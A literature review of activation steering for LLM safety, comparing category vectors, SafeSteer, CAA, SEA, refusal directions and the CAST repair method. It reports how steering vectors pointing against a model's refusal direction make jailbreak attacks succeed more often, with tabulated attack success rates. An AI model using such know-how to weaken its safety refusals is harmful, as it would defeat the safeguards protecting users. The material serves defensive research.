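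The effect depended mainly on how far a vector pointed along the model's refusal direction. Attacks succeeded less often when the vector pointed along this direction and more often when it pointed against it. In five of the six models, this overlap accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors under one of the attacks, but almost none in the smallest model. A vector that strongly reduced attack success also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless prompts.

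This matters for category vectors because they are computed by subtracting in the opposite order from the refusal direction. In a chat model, a category vector might therefore point partly against refusal and make the model easier to attack, even while steering the text towards harmless content. The 2024 experiments could hardly have tested this conjecture, because they used base models, which have little refusal behaviour to weaken.

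Li and colleagues tried removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, but this reduced the disturbance by only 11 to 25 percent on average. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had much more success by learning which part to remove. Their method, CAST, searches for a single direction whose removal from the steering vector restores the model's refusals of harmful requests. The vector must keep most of its intended effect, and the model must not refuse harmless requests more often.

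The 2024 experiments tested the method on three chat models, using vectors for three behaviours, in seven scenarios, six of which were attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, first averaged over all behaviours and scenarios and then in the worst case.

| Model | Average: unsteered | Average: steered | Average: after CAST | Worst case: unsteered | Worst case: steered | Worst case: after CAST |
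|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 15.7 | 43.5 | 63.5 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 7.5 | 20.6 | 59.5 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 51.2 | 8.3 |

On average, the repaired vectors kept between 88 and 113 percent of their intended effect, depending on the model. False refusals of everyday instructions hardly changed, but false refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vector.

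Li and Kasneci did not test category vectors, but one of their checks is directly relevant to the 2024 design. When they dropped both constraints and optimized the search for safety alone, the success rate of attacks on Llama fell slightly below its unsteered level, but false refusals rose by 50 percentage points. Testing only on harmful prompts would not have revealed that increase.

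## Comparison with other steering methods and with refusal directions

The 2024 experiments compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so they could not show whether category vectors work better than other ways of editing a model's activations. SafeSteer made the first such comparison. Three of the 2024 authors wrote it with Yftah Ziser. It appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and, in revised form, at the EMNLP conference that November. In the preprint, Ghosh and colleagues criticise the 2024 paper for having no baselines, and they read its helpfulness scores as a sign that its steering improved safety but reduced quality. The conference version leaves out this criticism.

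### Changes in SafeSteer

SafeSteer still subtracts unsafe activations from safe ones, prunes the pairs and adds the result to the attention output, but it changes where the vectors come from in two ways. Most of its figures for the base models are the same as those from 2024.

Ghosh and colleagues compute the vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat and add them to the base model, because they expect the chat model's activations to represent safety better. Panickssery and colleagues had already done the reverse, adding vectors from the base model to the chat model. The chat model's difference vectors are longest at layer 16, so Ghosh and colleagues add that layer to the list of layers to try.

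They also restrict the generic safe examples to prompt-reply pairs in which the reply contains some form of refusal. This is an odd choice for a method meant to avoid refusals, but they report that it keeps the steered text on topic. A likely reason is that refusals are mostly replies to harmful questions, so the safe and unsafe examples share more of their subject matter and the subtraction cancels more of it.

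The aim is a safe reply that stays on topic. In one printed sample, the steered model answers a request for insults about a mother of many children with compliments. The paper prints six successes and two failures from the base model, all for hate speech. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the failures are still less harmful than the unsteered replies. That is doubtful for one failure, where the steered reply contains three hostile stereotypes about a nationality and the unsteered reply contains one.

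Apart from these samples, there is little evidence that vectors from the chat model work on the base model. The paper charts the helpfulness of the steered base model but does not report how often its responses are unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues cite their comparison with other methods as support, but there they steered the chat model with its own vectors.

### SafeSteer compared with CAA and SEA

The two rival methods are CAA, which computes its vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, and spectral editing of activations (SEA), a 2024 method that Ziser co-developed. SEA applies a projection to the model's activations instead of adding a vector. The projection favours directions that line up with positive demonstrations and suppresses those that line up with negative ones. SEA finds these directions by measuring how the model's activations vary together with those for positive and negative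 demonstrations. Ghosh and colleagues used a version that first transforms the activations nonlinearly, so the edit need not be linear in the original space.

The comparison tested all three methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 150 test prompts from each of three BeaverTails categories. GPT-4 judged safety, and the Nemotron reward model scored helpfulness.

| Category | Measure | SafeSteer | CAA | SEA | Unsteered |
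|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | Unsafe replies (%) | 7.3 | 31.3 | 14 | not reported |
| | Helpfulness | 3.164 | 1.913 | 2.712 | 3.098 |
| Hate speech | Unsafe replies (%) | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | not reported |
| | Helpfulness | 3.462 | 1.964 | 2.769 | 3.287 |
| Terrorism, organised crime | Unsafe replies (%) | 2.7 | 14 | 20.8 | not reported |
| | Helpfulness | 3.029 | 1.881 | 2.755 | 3.301 |

SafeSteer had the lowest unsafe rate in two categories and tied with CAA in the third, and it was the most helpful of the three methods in all three. It was more helpful than the unsteered model on child abuse and hate speech, but less helpful on terrorism. Judging by the standard deviations in the paper, the gain on child abuse is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. The gain on hate speech is about twice its standard error, and the loss on terrorism is nearly four times its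 standard error.

The lack of an unsteered column matters more for safety. Ghosh and colleagues say that safety is not a major concern for Llama 2 chat, which suggests that its unsafe rate was already low. SafeSteer may have reduced that rate only slightly or not at all, and CAA's 31.3 percent could be an increase. The figures rank the three methods but do not show that any of them made the model safer. The CAM-Steer experiments provide better evidence, since SafeSteer raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's rate of safe responses there by ten percentage points over the unsteered model.

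The safety and helpfulness figures may also come from different settings. The paper lists a multiplier of 0.5 for SafeSteer and CAA in the helpfulness table and −0.5 in the safety table. With a vector defined as safe minus unsafe, a negative multiplier would push the model towards harm. The sign convention may have changed between the two experiments, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so we cannot conclude that a single setting gave both the low unsafe rates and the high helpfulness.

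An equal multiplier also doesn't guarantee equally strong steering, because the vectors can differ in length. Ghosh and colleagues rescaled the CAA vectors so that all categories had the same length at each layer, but they do not mention doing this for SafeSteer's vectors. CAA's low helpfulness could therefore come partly from steering too strongly. They did try other multipliers on the child abuse category. CAA was less helpful than SafeSteer overall, but SafeSteer's helpfulness dropped sharply beyond a multiplier of 1.0.

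The comparison also doesn't test SafeSteer's main aim, because the paper doesn't report how often the models refused. Llama 2 chat was trained to refuse harmful requests, so its unsteered replies presumably included many refusals, yet those replies averaged more than 3 for helpfulness overall. A steered model could score well on both measures by refusing just as often.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that SafeSteer is not reliable enough to be the only safeguard or content filter. They tested only a few categories, on Llama models of similar size. When steering fails, the model often produces an imagined conversation or a fictional story, or writes as if it were a person. They used no system prompt with SafeSteer and expect that adding one would prevent some of these failures.

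### Category vectors and refusal directions

Neither the 2024 paper nor SafeSteer includes a refusal direction among its baselines, so we can compare only the designs of the methods. A refusal direction would have been an obvious baseline for the chat model, since Arditi and colleagues had published their method a year before the SafeSteer preprint.

| | Category vector | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
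| Contrast | safe minus unsafe texts, for one category | harmful minus harmless requests, usually with all harms together |
| Activations used | attention output, averaged over tokens | residual stream at one token after the request |
| Place of intervention | attention output | residual stream |
| Type of model | base in 2024, base and chat in 2025 | chat |
| Intended reply | harmless and on topic | refusal |

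*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* gives some support for reading the attention output. It splits the refusal direction into the contributions of each layer's components. The attention components supply most of the signal that separates harmful from harmless content, while the contribution of the MLPs is more spread out and sometimes works against refusal. This result agrees with the preliminary tests that led Bhattacharjee and colleagues to choose the attention output, but it doesn't show that attention is also the best place to add a vector.

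The difference in contrast has larger consequences. Suppose we compute both vectors from the same prompts, at the same layer and position:

refusal direction = average on harmful prompts − average on harmless prompts

category vector = average on harmless prompts − average on harmful prompts

A refusal direction and a category vector would be exact negatives of each other if they were computed from the same texts, tokens and components. In practice these differ, so the vectors are not exact opposites, but their signs still reflect different aims. Adding a refusal direction moves the activations for any request towards those for a harmful one, so a chat model refuses, as it was trained to. Adding a category vector moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for a harmless one, which is meant to make the model continue with harmless text.

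On this interpretation, a category vector could weaken the signal that triggers refusal in a chat model without changing the subject of the reply. It would then have the same risk that Li and colleagues found in vectors pointing against the refusal direction.

The argument applies to vectors computed from prompts alone, as with CatQA. BeaverTails also contains replies, and SafeSteer's safe examples are replies that refuse. Subtracting unsafe replies from refusals should give a vector that points partly towards refusal, which may be why steering did not make Llama 2 chat answer most of the harmful prompts. Ghosh and colleagues do not report the angle between SafeSteer's vectors and the refusal direction, which would test this explanation.

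Lee and colleagues' conditional steering already gives some control by category with a single refusal vector. A separate refusal vector for each category would be worth the extra work only if refusals of different harms have different directions and adding those directions has different effects.

### Different directions for different kinds of refusal

Refusal seems to involve more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient-based search to find several directions that affect refusal independently. It also showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other when someone intervenes on them, so geometry alone cannot establish that they are separate mechanisms.

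*Refusal Steering* (December 2025) makes a weaker argument against a single refusal direction. Its evidence is that its steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model has sizeable values in many coordinates. But a vector is a single direction no matter how many coordinates it uses, as with the vector (1, 1), which uses both coordinates of a plane.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared categories directly. They assembled 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline. Some concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others asked for something the model cannot do, left out necessary information, or were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. For each set, they subtracted the mean activation on 32 ordinary prompts from the mean activation on 32 prompts to decline, using the chat versions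 of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B.

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Between pairs of refusal directions in Gemma, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and for several pairs it was close to 0. The directions for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing information or abilities. Much of the variation is therefore between safety and other reasons for refusing, rather than between kinds of harm.

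A cosine of 0.5 still leaves a good deal in common, since two random vectors with as many numbers as Gemma's activations would almost always have a cosine very close to 0. To see how such a value can arise, suppose that each direction consists of a shared part and a category-specific part of equal length, all at right angles to one another:

A = shared + a

B = shared + b

cosine of A and B = length of shared² ÷ (length of shared² + length of a²) = 1/2

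Joad and colleagues found a similar structure using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features appeared across the categories, and a long tail of others was specific to a subject or a style of refusal. Part of the similarity may also come from the experimental design, because most of the directions shared one pool of ordinary prompts.

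Steering had much the same effect along ten of the 11 directions. The test set had 100 prompts that the model should decline and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Steering along any of these ten directions made the models refuse 88 to 100 percent of the prompts they should decline and 85 to 100 percent of those they should answer. The direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect on Llama and left both of Qwen's refusal rates near 50 percent.

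At these strengths the models refused almost everything, so differences between the directions would be hard to see. Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths, though some of the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually. A hate-speech direction does not separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but because the rates combine different kinds of harm, we can't tell from them whether it raises refusal of hate speech more than refusal of requests about crime.

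The choice of direction mainly changed how the models refused. Directions from requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, directions from incomplete requests led to brief expressions of confusion, and safety directions led to replies about harm or the law. An operator who only wants to turn refusal up or down would gain little from storing all 11 directions.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this change of style in Gemma 2 9B with the decision to refuse held nearly constant. They used two kinds of request, harmful ones and ones that ask the model to reveal its own instructions. The model normally declines the second kind by talking about itself as a language model. When they added the direction for harmful content, it still refused at least 80 percent of the time, but its use of safety words such as "harmful"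 and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16.

The opposite experiment had a smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised the use of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference between the two effects as roughly tenfold, but their figures give increases of 7.82 and 2.54, a ratio of about three. Even that ratio is only a rough guide because the word lists differ.

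They used only ten prompts per category to find the directions and ten for each vocabulary measurement. The contrast with random vectors is large enough to make the main effect credible in this model, and it also appeared in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. In a separate test, Khindkar and Povarova switched off features associated with one category, which weakened refusal mainly in that category. This is some evidence that categories differ in more than wording, though a request for a model's instructions is very different from hate speech or fraud.

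### Training a model to separate its refusals

Developers can also train a model to keep its kinds of refusal apart, for example by starting each refusal in the training data with a special token for its category, such as violence or self-harm. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found separable directions for the categories in the residual stream of a version of Llama 3 8B trained this way. They turned these directions into steering vectors and added a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to determine whether to steer towards refusal or away from it.

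A second version combines the category directions into a single intervention. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the method first rescales them to even out the variation, then learns how to mix the category directions. This version worked on other models with the same architecture without further training.

Both versions increased refusal of harmful requests and reduced over-refusal, whereas Joad and colleagues found that both kinds of refusal rose together. The most likely explanation is the probe, which lets Alagharu and colleagues push in different directions depending on the prompt, while Joad and colleagues pushed every prompt towards refusal. An experimenter would need to use the same probe with a single refusal direction to find out how much the categories add. The separable directions also come from a model trained on refusals labelled by category, so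 they are weak evidence that ordinary chat models have such directions.

### How far the 2026 results apply to category vectors

None of these three 2026 studies tested vectors computed as safe minus unsafe, but some of their geometric results also apply to such vectors, because reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged. If two categories share a generic safe set, their safe-minus-unsafe vectors have the same cosine similarity as the corresponding harmful-minus-harmless directions, provided that both pairs are computed from the same texts, model, layer, component and token position.

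Values of 0.4 to 0.6 are a reasonable first guess for category vectors computed from prompts in a chat model, using generic safe texts. They are a poor guide for vectors computed from matched texts, where each category has its own safe average. They may not hold in base models either, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about those.

The findings about the effects of steering are harder to apply to category-wise safety steering. Refusals are much alike whatever the request, so it is not surprising that many directions can produce one. A useful harmless reply about fraud has little in common with one about self-harm, so the category-specific part of a vector could matter more there. But in the CAM-Steer experiments, which did use safe and unsafe activations, weighting all seven category vectors equally lowered performance by at most 2.6 percentage points. The part that the vectors share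 may account for most of the effect in that case too.
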